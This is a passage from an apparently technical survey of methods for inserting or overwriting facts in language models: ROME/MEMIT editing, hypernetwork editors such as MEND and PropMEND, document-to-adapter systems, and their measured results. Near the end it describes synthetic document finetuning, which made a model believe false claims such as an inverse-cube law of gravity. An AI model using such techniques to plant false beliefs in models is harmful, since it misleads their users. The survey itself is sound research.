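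They also report that older editing methods worked much better on complex questions when applied to recent chat models and tested in ordinary conversation. They attribute this to the models' growing ability to combine facts as they reason. This matches Balesni and colleagues' finding that finetuned models could combine two invented facts once they wrote out the steps. In such a test, the edit only has to make the new fact available for recall, and the model combines it with other facts in its written answer.

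### Collapse after many edits

Each edit disturbs the layer a little, and the disturbances add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J one after another. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model got steadily worse at facts about similar subjects. The model forgot about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, but MEMIT's new edits succeeded less reliably. ROME continued to insert every new fact until the model suddenly collapsed.

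Lyu and colleagues compared methods for making repeated edits to Llama-3-8B. By the end, 2.0% of ROME's edits and 34.6% of MEMIT's were correct on the question-answering dataset ZsRE. In earlier tests of isolated edits to Llama2-7B, ROME scored about 97% on the same kind of question, so a score for isolated edits is a poor guide to performance on repeated ones.

Even a single ROME edit can seriously damage a model. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. One ROME edit raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and in extreme cases to over a million. Writing 1,000 facts at once with MEMIT raised it only to 17.9. ROME did less damage to newer models, where a single edit raised perplexity from 9.46 to 9.59 in Llama-3.2 and from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen2.5-7B.

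All of these edits except possibly some on ZsRE contradicted what the models had learned, so they don't show how much damage invented facts would do. An experimenter who needs only one fact at a time can avoid accumulated damage by starting from the original weights for each edit. She should still check perplexity after every edit, since results from a collapsed model aren't evidence about generalization.

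### Old facts that survive an edit

Holmov and colleagues found that much of the old knowledge of a fact remains in a model after the fact is edited. They trained a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that deletes some entries of an edited weight matrix. They trained the same mask on 3,000 edits to make the original answer more probable than the edited one, while deleting few weights and keeping the model's other behaviour close to the original. They then tested it on 1,700 new edits involving the same ten relations.

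| Method and model | Weights deleted in the layer (%) | Unseen edits reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 | 10.0 | 79 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 68 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 | 8.8 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9 | 70 |

In 60 to 78% of the unseen cases, the model's most probable next token returned to what it had been before the edit. The mask had never been trained on those answers, so it could not have memorized them. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask before editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%.

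They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them, by adding a strong signal that attracts too much attention in later layers. The old fact's survival is not very surprising, because ROME changes only one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and any part of the fact stored in the other 47 must remain. The same positions in the matrix also matter for unrelated facts. This result is more informative, because it suggests that edits partly work through a common route that has little to do with where the model stored each original fact.

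An edit that contradicts a fact the model already learned can therefore fail to produce the new fact's consequences, because the old fact is still active in other layers. An invented fact has no earlier version to suppress, so ROME may work better on an invented person such as Tomasz Velderin than on the Eiffel Tower. The experimenter could also stop the search for $v^*$ earlier, since there would be no strong old answer to override.

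### The dispute over location

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that they had found where GPT stores facts. When they tried edits at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, the edits worked best at the last token of the subject. Edits around layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had identified, generalized best to rewordings. However, this comparison used averages over many facts, which could agree even if tracing a particular fact gave no information about the best place to edit it.

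Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two fact by fact. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly. For each one, they measured the tracing effect at nine of the model's 28 layers and then edited the fact at each of those layers. Their main score was the share of the possible increase in the new object's probability that the edit achieved:

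$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)} .$$

A strong tracing effect at a layer did not predict a successful edit there, as it should if a model's facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for ROME on GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. Tracing also placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range the editing methods normally change, yet edits within that range still worked.

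ROME's scores had little variance to explain. They were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% may reflect ROME's failure at that layer. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they measured success on rewordings or on similar subjects, and when they used MEMIT or finetuning of selected layers instead of ROME. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL and for a second dataset.

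They then changed the editing task to make it more like causal tracing. In the closest version, they added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the correct answer despite the noise. Even with finetuning, where the relationship was strongest, the tracing effect explained only about 3% of the variance beyond what the layer explained. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that some of them happen to do so, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

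Given this result, a successful edit doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer. Causal tracing could still be right about where information flows in the unedited model. As Hase and colleagues argue, where information flows and where an edit works may be different questions.

It also doesn't show that location is unimportant, because their scores covered only recall and locality. When Feng and colleagues froze different layers during finetuning, their model recalled every fact, but the conclusions it drew depended on which layers had learned the fact. Meng and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. When they edited attention in the late layers instead of a middle MLP layer, the model could repeat the new fact but generalized poorly.

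If the same holds for ROME, an edit in a middle layer should help more when the edited fact is the first step of an inference than when it is the second. The RippleEdits averages don't show this, since ROME scored about 38% on both kinds of question. But they are a weak test, because the two kinds of question had different answers, some of which may have been easier to guess, and Cohen and colleagues didn't vary the layer. A better experiment would be to write the same invented facts into early, middle and late layers and ask the same two-hop questions each time.

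### ROME as a probe of learning

Experimenters can use ROME to test whether a particular weight change is enough to produce an answer. If they write Velderin's home into layer 18 and the model then generates the answer that his neighbours speak Vietnamese, the rest of the network can use a fact from that layer, but they still don't know whether training would have put it there.

A failed edit is harder to interpret. The edited layer may come too late in the model for the inference, or the search may have found a vector that produces the word "Hanoi" without representing the city. The model may also be unable to combine the two facts at all. She can distinguish between some of these explanations by trying other layers and optimizing $v^*$ over many sentences about Velderin instead of one.

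The experimenter can easily try other layers because she controls which weights change. She can write the same fact into layers 5, 18 and 40 while keeping every other weight fixed, whereas finetuning normally changes many layers together. She can also use the formula to calculate, before testing the model, how much of the correction will also apply to another name. This is useful with invented people, whose names may share tokens and so have similar keys. If most of Velderin's correction would also apply to Marek Solvane, she can choose a different name.

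The experimenter can repeat such tests on thousands of facts because each edit takes little compute. Once she has estimated $C$, a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one A6000 GPU. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* reports about nine hours for 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, or roughly three seconds each. With ROME, she can edit each fact into a fresh copy of the model, which would take much more compute if each copy needed a finetuning run.

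ROME also provides a causal test of whether a middle layer can supply a fact. Meng and colleagues changed one matrix in a middle layer and got the new answer to reworded questions, which showed that it can. Observing that the layer is active when the model recalls a fact would not have shown this. Later work found that many other layers can do the same and that the original fact often survives elsewhere, so the result only establishes what the layer is able to do.

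## Hypernetworks that predict the weight change

Meng and colleagues derived the formula for ROME's weight change by hand. A hypernetwork instead learns from examples how to calculate a weight change. Researchers collect thousands of examples, each with a new fact and questions to ask the updated model, and train the hypernetwork until its weight changes lead the model to answer those questions correctly. After this one-time training, each further fact needs a single pass through the hypernetwork, although older hypernetworks also need the fact's gradient.

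In each training step, the hypernetwork turns a fact into a weight change. The training program applies this change, measures the updated model's loss on the practice questions, and uses the gradient of that loss to update the hypernetwork. The language model's original weights stay fixed. This method gives researchers more control than finetuning on the text of a fact, because they can train the hypernetwork to produce whatever abilities they want the updated model to have.

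### The first fact editor of this kind

The editor that De Cao and colleagues built in 2021 starts from the ordinary finetuning gradient. A small recurrent network reads the question, the old answer and the new answer, and its output determines how to adjust the gradient of each weight matrix:

$$\Delta W = \sigma(\eta)\,\big(\hat\alpha \odot \nabla_W L + \hat\beta\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so $\hat\alpha$ rescales each entry of the gradient separately, and $\hat\beta$ adds a correction. The factor $\sigma(\eta)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can switch off the change for a whole matrix. Both $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ are outer products, so the network only has to output vectors. A version that didn't use the gradient learned far too slowly.

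De Cao and colleagues limited how much an edit could change the model's other outputs, and during training they lowered that limit by a fifth whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of its edits.

They also suggested that the trained editor could be used as a "probe" to find which parts of a model need to change to alter a fact. Its updates were concentrated in a few parts of the network, although nothing in the training encouraged this. These weren't the parts with the largest gradients, which shows that the largest gradients aren't a reliable guide to where an edit will work best. The location of the updates is weak evidence about where the model stores facts, because Hase and colleagues later found that edits can work well in layers where causal tracing doesn't place the fact.

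The method worked on versions of BERT and BART with fewer than 150 million parameters. When Mitchell and colleagues tried it on models with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, at most 4% of its edits succeeded.

### MEND step by step

Gradients are large inputs for a hypernetwork. If a layer is 10,000 numbers wide, its gradient matrix has $10^8$ entries. A linear map from these entries to two vectors of length 10,000 would need $2 \times 10^{12}$ weights, far more than the language model itself has. For each token, MEND instead reads the two factors of the gradient $\delta u^{\top}$. These are the error signal $\delta$ and the layer's input $u$, which together contain only $2 \times 10^4$ numbers.

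MEND makes an edit in three steps:

1. The program gives the model a question and the new answer, such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and "Boris Johnson". It computes the usual loss and keeps $u$ and $\delta$ for every token at each layer it will edit.
2. A small network takes each pair $(u, \delta)$ and outputs two new vectors of the same lengths, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$.
3. The weight change for the layer is $\Delta W = -\alpha \sum_t \tilde\delta_t \tilde u_t^{\top}$, where $\alpha$ is a step size that MEND learns for each layer.

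In training, the edited model, with weights $\tilde W$, then has to answer a reworded question $x'$, such as "Who is the UK PM?", for which the right answer is $y'$. It also processes an unrelated input $x_{\text{loc}}$, such as a question about Messi's team. These two tests give the two terms of the training loss:

$$L_{\text{e}} = -\log p_{\tilde W}(y' \mid x'), \qquad L_{\text{loc}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big).$$

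The first term is small if the edited model gives the new answer to the reworded question, and the second is small if the edit barely changes the model's output probabilities on the unrelated input. Mitchell and colleagues minimized $0.1\,L_{\text{e}} + L_{\text{loc}}$, changing only the hypernetwork's weights.

Before training, the small network copies its input, so MEND starts as an ordinary finetuning step and learns to modify it. $\tilde u$ determines which other inputs receive the correction, since an input $x$ receives it in proportion to $\tilde u \cdot x$. ROME controls this with the matrix $C^{-1}$. $\tilde\delta$ determines how the correction changes the layer's output.

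On the small model distilGPT-2, 86% of edits succeeded when MEND could change both vectors, 80% when it could change only $\delta$, and 63% when it could change only $u$. Starting MEND's network from random weights lowered success more than either restriction did, to 27%.

#### What MEND's results cover

Mitchell and colleagues measured success as the average accuracy on the edited inputs and their variants. On T5-XL, a question-answering model with 2.8 billion parameters, MEND scored 88% and finetuning on the single example scored 58%. On T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, the scores were nearly equal, at 89% and 87%.

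On GPT-J, MEND scored 88% and finetuning 80%, but the test didn't involve facts. The new "answer" was ten tokens that a smaller model had generated to continue a Wikipedia passage, and the "reworded" input was the same passage with its beginning cut off. MEND damaged the model much less, raising its perplexity by 0.031 compared with 0.125 for finetuning.

The training loss doesn't prevent every mistake. After MEND edited a small T5 model to give the name of Mexico's president, the model gave the same name for the vice president. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen unrelated questions are too easy a test of locality, because the hypernetwork rarely has to distinguish between similar facts. They also acknowledge that rewordings don't test whether a model can use the new fact, for example to answer whether Boris Johnson is a private citizen.

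### Many facts at once

To insert several facts, MEND adds up their weight changes. This works less well as the number of facts grows. With BART-base, success fell from 98% for a single edit to 67% for 125 edits at once, even though Mitchell and colleagues trained the hypernetwork for each batch size.

Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, attribute the problem to edits that cancel each other out. In a made-up example, a layer has a single output, which one edit should raise by 1 for the key $(1, 0)$ and another should lower by 1 for the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. The weight changes $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.8, -0.6)$ each achieve their own edit when applied alone, but their sum, $(0.2, -0.6)$, changes the two outputs by only $0.2$ and $-0.2$.

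Their method, MALMEN, keeps MEND's hypernetwork but replaces the sum. It first calculates the change in output that each edit would produce for its own key. With the keys as columns of $U$ and these desired changes as columns of $D$, it looks for one weight change $S$ that produces them all as closely as possible:

$$\min_S\; \lVert SU - D \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert S \rVert^2, \qquad S^* = D U^{\top}(U U^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

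In the example, when $\lambda$ is close to zero, the solution is $(1, -3)$, which produces both changes exactly but also lowers the output for the key $(0, 1)$ by 3. A larger $\lambda$ reduces such side effects but makes the two edits less exact. MALMEN learns a value of $\lambda$ for each layer.

The formula closely resembles MEMIT's, but has $\lambda I$ in place of the matrix $C$, which protects the directions that ordinary text uses most. MALMEN instead relies mostly on the hypernetwork's training to protect other knowledge. Tan and colleagues report that MALMEN can edit up to thousands of facts at once, hundreds of times more than MEND, and that it outperforms MEMIT.

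They also write that earlier hypernetworks train on one fixed state of the language model, so these hypernetworks tend to overfit to that state and need retraining after a few successive updates. An experimenter comparing many checkpoints of a model may therefore need a new hypernetwork for each one.

### Training on consequences

*PropMEND* changes MEND's practice questions. Instead of a reworded version of the trained question, the updated model has to answer questions whose answers follow from the new fact. After learning that Keir Starmer became prime minister of the UK, for example, it has to say in which year the prime minister was born. If $q_1, \dots, q_P$ are these questions and $a_1, \dots, a_P$ their answers, the first term of the training loss becomes

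$$L_{\text{e}} = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_{\tilde W}(a_i \mid q_i).$$

PropMEND also computes the initial gradient from every token of a plain statement, so the fact doesn't have to be written as a question and answer. The hypernetwork receives no questions about the consequences of the test facts, so it has to transform the statement's gradient into a weight change that supports the inferences.

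#### Results on RippleEdits

The first test used RippleEdits, the dataset of consequences that Cohen and colleagues built, with 3,686 edits for training the hypernetwork and 500 for testing. The model was Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters, after brief finetuning to give short answers. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct, with these results in percent:

| Method | Consequences, answer stated in the new fact | Consequences, answer not stated | Facts that should not change |
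|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Finetuning all weights | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |

(The last column covers only questions whose answers the new fact doesn't state, which is most of them.)

An overall score can be misleading because it combines the first two columns. Finetuning raised the first score by more than 60 points, but a model can answer those questions by repeating a name from the new fact. On questions that required other knowledge, finetuning did slightly worse than no update. PropMEND more than doubled the unedited model's score on these questions and did as well as putting the fact in the prompt. The scores are still low, partly because the small model knew little about the obscure people and places in many of the questions.

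The new fact gives no information about the answers in the last column, yet the model got 35.4% of them right after a PropMEND edit, compared with 27.7% before. The hypernetwork probably learned something general from its practice edits, such as the kinds of answers used in the dataset, and added it along with each fact. This may also explain some of the improvement on consequences.

#### Entities and relations the hypernetwork has not seen

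A second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, makes the source of the gain easier to see. Each text is about an invented person or company and names three well-known real entities. One says that Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S., spent most of his adult life in South Korea and later lived in China. A question might then ask for the capital of the country where he spent his adult life. The researchers first gave the model, Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, extra training on 500 questions about the real entities.

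The hypernetwork trained on 4,000 of these texts. The tests used new texts, either with entities and relations from its training or with ones it had never met. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| New fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| Finetuning all weights | 12.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
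| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |

With familiar entities and relations, PropMEND slightly outperformed the prompt. But the dataset contains only 189 real entities, so each one used in training appeared more than 60 times on average. The hypernetwork could have learned to link "Seoul", "won" and "Korean" to the name of anyone who lives in South Korea. The model would then only have to recall those links, without using its own knowledge of South Korea.

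The larger version supports this suspicion. Its hypernetwork had 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the language model, while the smaller version's had 163 million. It trained on 30,000 texts. The score on familiar entities and relations rose to 98.5%, but the score when both were new hardly changed.

The results for new entities are more informative because the hypernetwork had not been trained on their capitals or currencies. It had still been trained on questions about other entities' capitals and currencies, so it could have learned a general way to make a new fact usable for such questions. When the relations were also new, 17.7% of answers were correct, compared with 9.1% without an update. This suggests that what it learned helps a little with other kinds of inference, but much less than the headline result implies.

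An ablation by the same researchers confirms how much the practice questions matter. In a version of PropMEND that edits only five layers, they replaced the consequence questions used in training with rewordings. Its score on familiar entities and relations fell from 56.7% to 10.6%, close to MEND's. They kept the language model, the edited layers and the test the same.

### From a document to an adapter

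Newer systems generate a LoRA adapter directly from a document and don't need its gradient. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train their hypernetwork to make a model without the document answer as the same model would with the document in its prompt. If $c$ is the document, $x$ a question and $H_\phi(c)$ the generated adapter, the hypernetwork minimizes

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

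on average over many documents and questions. Training a separate adapter to do this for each document is known as context distillation. The hypernetwork learns to do in one pass what context distillation does by repeated training.

The system generates an adapter by first running the document through the frozen language model. For each layer, eight learned query vectors then gather information from all the document's tokens, and each of the eight results becomes one row of $A$ and one column of $B$. The adapter changes only the second matrix of each MLP layer, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. The system splits long documents into chunks and combines the resulting adapters, so the rank grows with the number of chunks.

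In one test, each document contained a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" at a random point in irrelevant text. The hypernetwork was trained on texts of up to 256 tokens, but the model recalled the number almost perfectly from documents of about 40,000 tokens, five times the model's maximum prompt length. The number is an invented fact, but the test covers only recall, and the hypernetwork had been trained to store this kind of sentence.

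On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters and a generated adapter reached 82.5% of the score it had with the passage in its prompt. Generating the adapter took less than a second. Ordinary context distillation did worse when Charakorn and colleagues limited its computing time, but this result doesn't show how it would do without a limit.

*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same goal with a different architecture. It adds learned memory tokens after the document and collects their vectors at every layer of the language model. A small transformer then exchanges information between tokens and between layers, and the system reshapes the transformer's output directly into adapter weights. *SHINE* uses enough memory tokens that their vectors contain at least as many numbers as the adapter.

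In Doc-to-LoRA, a layer's adapter depends only on the document's vectors at earlier depths, while in SHINE later layers can also influence the adapters of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues compare this to backpropagation, in which the error signal for an early layer depends on the layers after it. They trained the hypernetwork on 6 billion tokens of general text, then on questions and answers about given texts.

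In both systems, the language model reads the document before the hypernetwork produces the adapter. If the document says that Tomasz Velderin lives in Hanoi, the model's vectors may already contain information about Vietnam or Vietnamese, as they would if the sentence were in a prompt. The hypernetwork can then copy this information into the adapter. If the model later answers "Vietnamese", it may have connected Hanoi with Vietnamese while reading the document, before the fact was in its weights.

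### What improves with size

Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, measured how hypernetworks improve as they and their target models grow. They used facts from a large public database to generate 1.25 million training questions, each requiring one to four facts in sequence. For each question, the hypernetwork received one relevant fact and three random ones, then generated an adapter for the later half of a frozen Qwen2.5 model. Any other facts needed for a multi-step answer had to come from knowledge already stored in the two networks.

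The loss $L$ roughly followed a power law, $L = a x^b$, where $x$ is whatever the researchers increased. Doubling $x$ therefore multiplies the loss by $2^b$. The exponents they report imply these reductions, in percent, for each doubling:

| What doubles | Familiar domains | New domains | New domains, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the hypernetwork | 6.4 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Depth of the hypernetwork | 5.9 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
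| Number of facts supplied | 5.4 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Size of the target model | 14.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Size of the target model, LoRA finetuning | 15.9 | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Size of the target model, full finetuning | 15.9 | 11.9 | 4.7 |

A larger target model helped most. But the hypernetwork also grew, from 310 million to 2.8 billion parameters, because a larger model needs larger adapters, so the target model's size may not explain all of the improvement. Rewording the questions weakened every trend. Supplying more facts also helped, which is puzzling because all of the additional facts were irrelevant. Dhankhar and colleagues say that more facts help the hypernetwork identify the relevant one, but the longer input also meant more computation per question.

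They conclude that hypernetworks generalize to new domains better than finetuning and that the advantage grows with the target model's size. The evidence for this is weak, because a steeper slope doesn't by itself mean a lower loss at the sizes tested, and the unedited model already contained more knowledge of the new domains than of the familiar ones.

More seriously, the paper is inconsistent about whether the hypernetwork receives the relevant fact at test time. None of the facts behind the test questions appeared in training. If the hypernetwork received them and the finetuned models did not, the comparison was unfair to finetuning. If neither received them, no method could have learned the tested facts, and the scores reflect the model's earlier knowledge and its skill at answering this type of question. Until this is clear, the study is better evidence about how hypernetworks scale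 than about how well they teach facts.

### Generated adapters and trained adapters

A generated adapter need not resemble the one that finetuning would produce from the same text. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Latent Merger*, using passages from SQuAD. For each passage, they generated one adapter with one of the new systems, trained a second on the passage's text, and trained a third on questions and answers about it.

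They treated the complete weight change for each passage as a single vector. They measured the length of each vector, the average cosine between the vectors for different passages, and how much of the total squared length lies along the strongest single direction.

| Model | Adapter | Length | Cosine between passages | Share of strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
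| Gemma-2 2B | Trained on text | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Trained on questions | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained on text | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained on questions | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

These results support the claim that generated and trained adapters lie in different regions of weight space, at least for these two systems. Trained adapters for different passages are nearly orthogonal. SHINE's adapters are mostly the same for every passage, and Doc-to-LoRA's adapters also have a part in common, but a smaller one.

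The shared part can't contain the facts of a particular passage, but it may prepare the model to answer questions about a text that isn't in its prompt. The part that varies also seems unusually large. If each SHINE adapter is the sum of a common vector and an individual vector orthogonal to it, a cosine of 0.888 means the individual vector has about 11% of the squared length. Its length is then about 70, still eight times that of an adapter trained on the text.

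Combining adapters gives further evidence that SHINE's adapters share a large common part. With the adapter for the right passage alone, the model scored 56.8 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. When Yang and colleagues added the adapters for two passages together, the score fell to 12.2, and with five it fell to zero. Averaging the adapters, which keeps the common part at its normal size, gave 44.3 for two passages and 29.2 for five. Combining the hypernetwork's internal vectors before generating a single adapter gave higher scores of 50.2 and 39.8.

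However, LoRA training usually starts from a random matrix $A$, which could make two adapters nearly orthogonal even if they come from the same passage. Training twice on each passage from different starting points would show how much this contributes to the low similarity between generated and trained adapters. Distance in weight space also doesn't measure difference in behaviour, since many weight changes can produce the same answers. Still, the results make it risky to treat a generated adapter as a low-compute prediction of what finetuning would have done.

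### What a correct answer proves

A successful edit by a hypernetwork shows that some weight change lets the model answer the consequence questions. This is useful to know when finetuning fails on the same questions. On Controlled RippleEdit, finetuning all the weights scored 12%, while PropMEND, which changed only the upper half of the layers, scored 64%. A change to those layers could therefore support many of the answers, but finetuning on the text didn't find it.

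A hypernetwork can be trained specifically to find weight changes that help a model with the consequences of a new fact. ROME doesn't optimize its edits for consequences, so it can't show as directly that such changes exist. But if a hypernetwork fails, it may have had too little training, so the failure doesn't show that no suitable change exists.

Success also doesn't show that the model itself combined the new fact with an old one, because the hypernetwork may have added the conclusion to the weights. PropMEND's ablation shows that the same model can appear good or bad at using new facts depending on how researchers trained the editor. Combining Doc-to-LoRA adapters to answer questions that need two documents gave a similar result. The learned method of combining them scored 36%, no better than simple averaging, after training on questions about single passages, and 42% after training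 on a mixture that included two-document questions.

An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by controlling what the hypernetwork is trained on. Suppose she finetunes the language model to teach it that people in the invented city of Orvel speak Tasmeric, also invented. She then trains a hypernetwork for this model on facts about residents of real cities, with no mention of Orvel or Tasmeric, and uses it to insert the fact that Tomasz Velderin lives in Orvel. If the edited model predicts that his neighbours speak Tasmeric, the link between Orvel and Tasmeric must have come from the language model.

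With a system such as Doc-to-LoRA, she would also have to check whether the language model had made the connection while reading the document. She could do this by teaching the model about Tasmeric only after generating the adapter for Velderin. The adapter then can't contain the language, although the adapter may work less well on a model whose weights have changed.

Hypernetworks are attractive for tests on thousands of separate facts because they are fast. For 50 texts from Controlled RippleEdit, finetuning all the weights added 1,442 seconds to the running time, MEMIT added 1,059 and PropMEND added 102. These times exclude training the hypernetwork. Training MEND takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. An experimenter with only twenty invented residents would probably still finish sooner with ordinary finetuning.

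## The same facts taught by different methods

Finetuning, model editing and hypernetworks can each insert new facts or overwrite old ones, which makes six combinations. Researchers have tried all six, but most studies cover only one or two, each with its own models and questions.

A few studies compared several update rules on the same test. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, taught models about things new to them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used both new and contradicting facts, but mostly contradicting ones. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, and Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, worked mainly with contradicting facts. The grid below lists these studies with some from earlier sections.

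| Kind of fact | Finetuning | Locate-and-edit | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, or new to the model | Berglund and colleagues; Feng and colleagues; Balesni and colleagues; Onoe and colleagues; Slocum and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues (recent facts); Onoe and colleagues; Slocum and colleagues | Onoe and colleagues; *PropMEND* |
| Contradicting | Zhu and colleagues; Clemente and colleagues; Slocum and colleagues; Gangadhar and Stratos; Wen and Zhang | Meng and colleagues; Cohen and colleagues; Slocum and colleagues; Gangadhar and Stratos; Wen and Zhang | De Cao and colleagues; Gangadhar and Stratos; Wen and Zhang |

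We have the least evidence about how model editing works when the inserted facts don't contradict anything the model has learned, though this would be the most useful comparison with finetuning on invented facts.

### One sentence about something new

Onoe and colleagues tested what a model can infer from a one-sentence definition, such as whether a model that learns *Dracula* is a drama horror television serial also predicts that the show makes people feel scared. Their test has 170 examples about 85 television shows, natural disasters and made-up people, each with a short list of possible answers. In 92 examples, the answer appears in the definition. For each definition, they updated the model from its original weights and checked whether the correct answer had become the most probable one.

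They tested MEND on two models and ROME on a third, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Method | GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) | T5 Large (770 million) | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 42.9 | 32.9 |
| Finetuning all weights | 57.7 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Finetuning the last layer | 48.8 | 52.9 | 46.5 |
| MEND | 41.8 | 43.5 | – |
| ROME | – | – | 54.3 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0 | 73.5 | 64.1 |

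Full finetuning beat both editors and came within 1 to 9 points of the prompt, but it also reduced accuracy on questions about other entities the most. On those questions, GPT-Neo's accuracy fell from 34.1% to 18.3% after finetuning but was 34.4% after MEND. GPT-2 XL's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 24.1% after finetuning and to 29.9% after ROME.

Both editors were at a disadvantage. ROME needs a subject, a relation and an object, so it could insert only one attribute of each entity. Onoe and colleagues trained MEND on generated continuations of Wikipedia text, which did not train it to carry an inserted fact through to its consequences. *PropMEND* later showed how much such training matters.

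In a harder test, the models had to fill gaps in real Wikipedia sentences about entities that first appeared between January 2020 and September 2021. GPT-Neo's training text dates from 2020, so it may mention some of these entities. The measure was perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-Neo started at 38.8, and putting the entity's definition in the prompt lowered this to 22.5. Finetuning lowered it only to 36.8, and MEND raised it to 48.6. ROME gave GPT-2 XL a perplexity above 100, but Onoe and colleagues left this result out of their main table because the definitions did not fit the format ROME requires.

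The learning rate for finetuning was over a hundred times lower here than in the first test, so the model may have hardly changed. However, raising the rate tenfold and training for longer on a sample of the sentences made perplexity worse. When the missing words appeared in the definition, finetuning lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity from 21.1 to 12.1, MEND lowered it to 12.6, and the prompt lowered it to 3.2.

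Onoe and colleagues conclude that these methods may only let a model reproduce what the definition says. That is too pessimistic as a general claim about finetuning, because the models of Feng and colleagues drew inferences from single sentences. The Wikipedia gaps are also hard to fill, even for people. Still, results improved when the definition was in the prompt, which shows that the definitions had useful information that the updates failed to make available. For the two GPT models, putting another entity's definition in the prompt made the results worse, so the gain didn't come just from the extra text.

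### Forty thousand documents about one claim

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on a large body of generated text instead of a single sentence. Slocum and colleagues began with a description, up to several paragraphs long, of a world in which a claim is true, including background, supporting evidence and possible consequences. A language model used this description to propose kinds of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas for individual documents, and then wrote and revised them. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

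They taught the model one claim at a time, 24 in all, at four levels of plausibility:

| Level | Number of claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's training cutoff | 5 | Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
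| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

They compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each claim (instructions a chat model reads before the conversation), and they kept the most convincing one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence facts, and Claude rewrote each fact as a subject and an object to be changed.

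#### Using the claim

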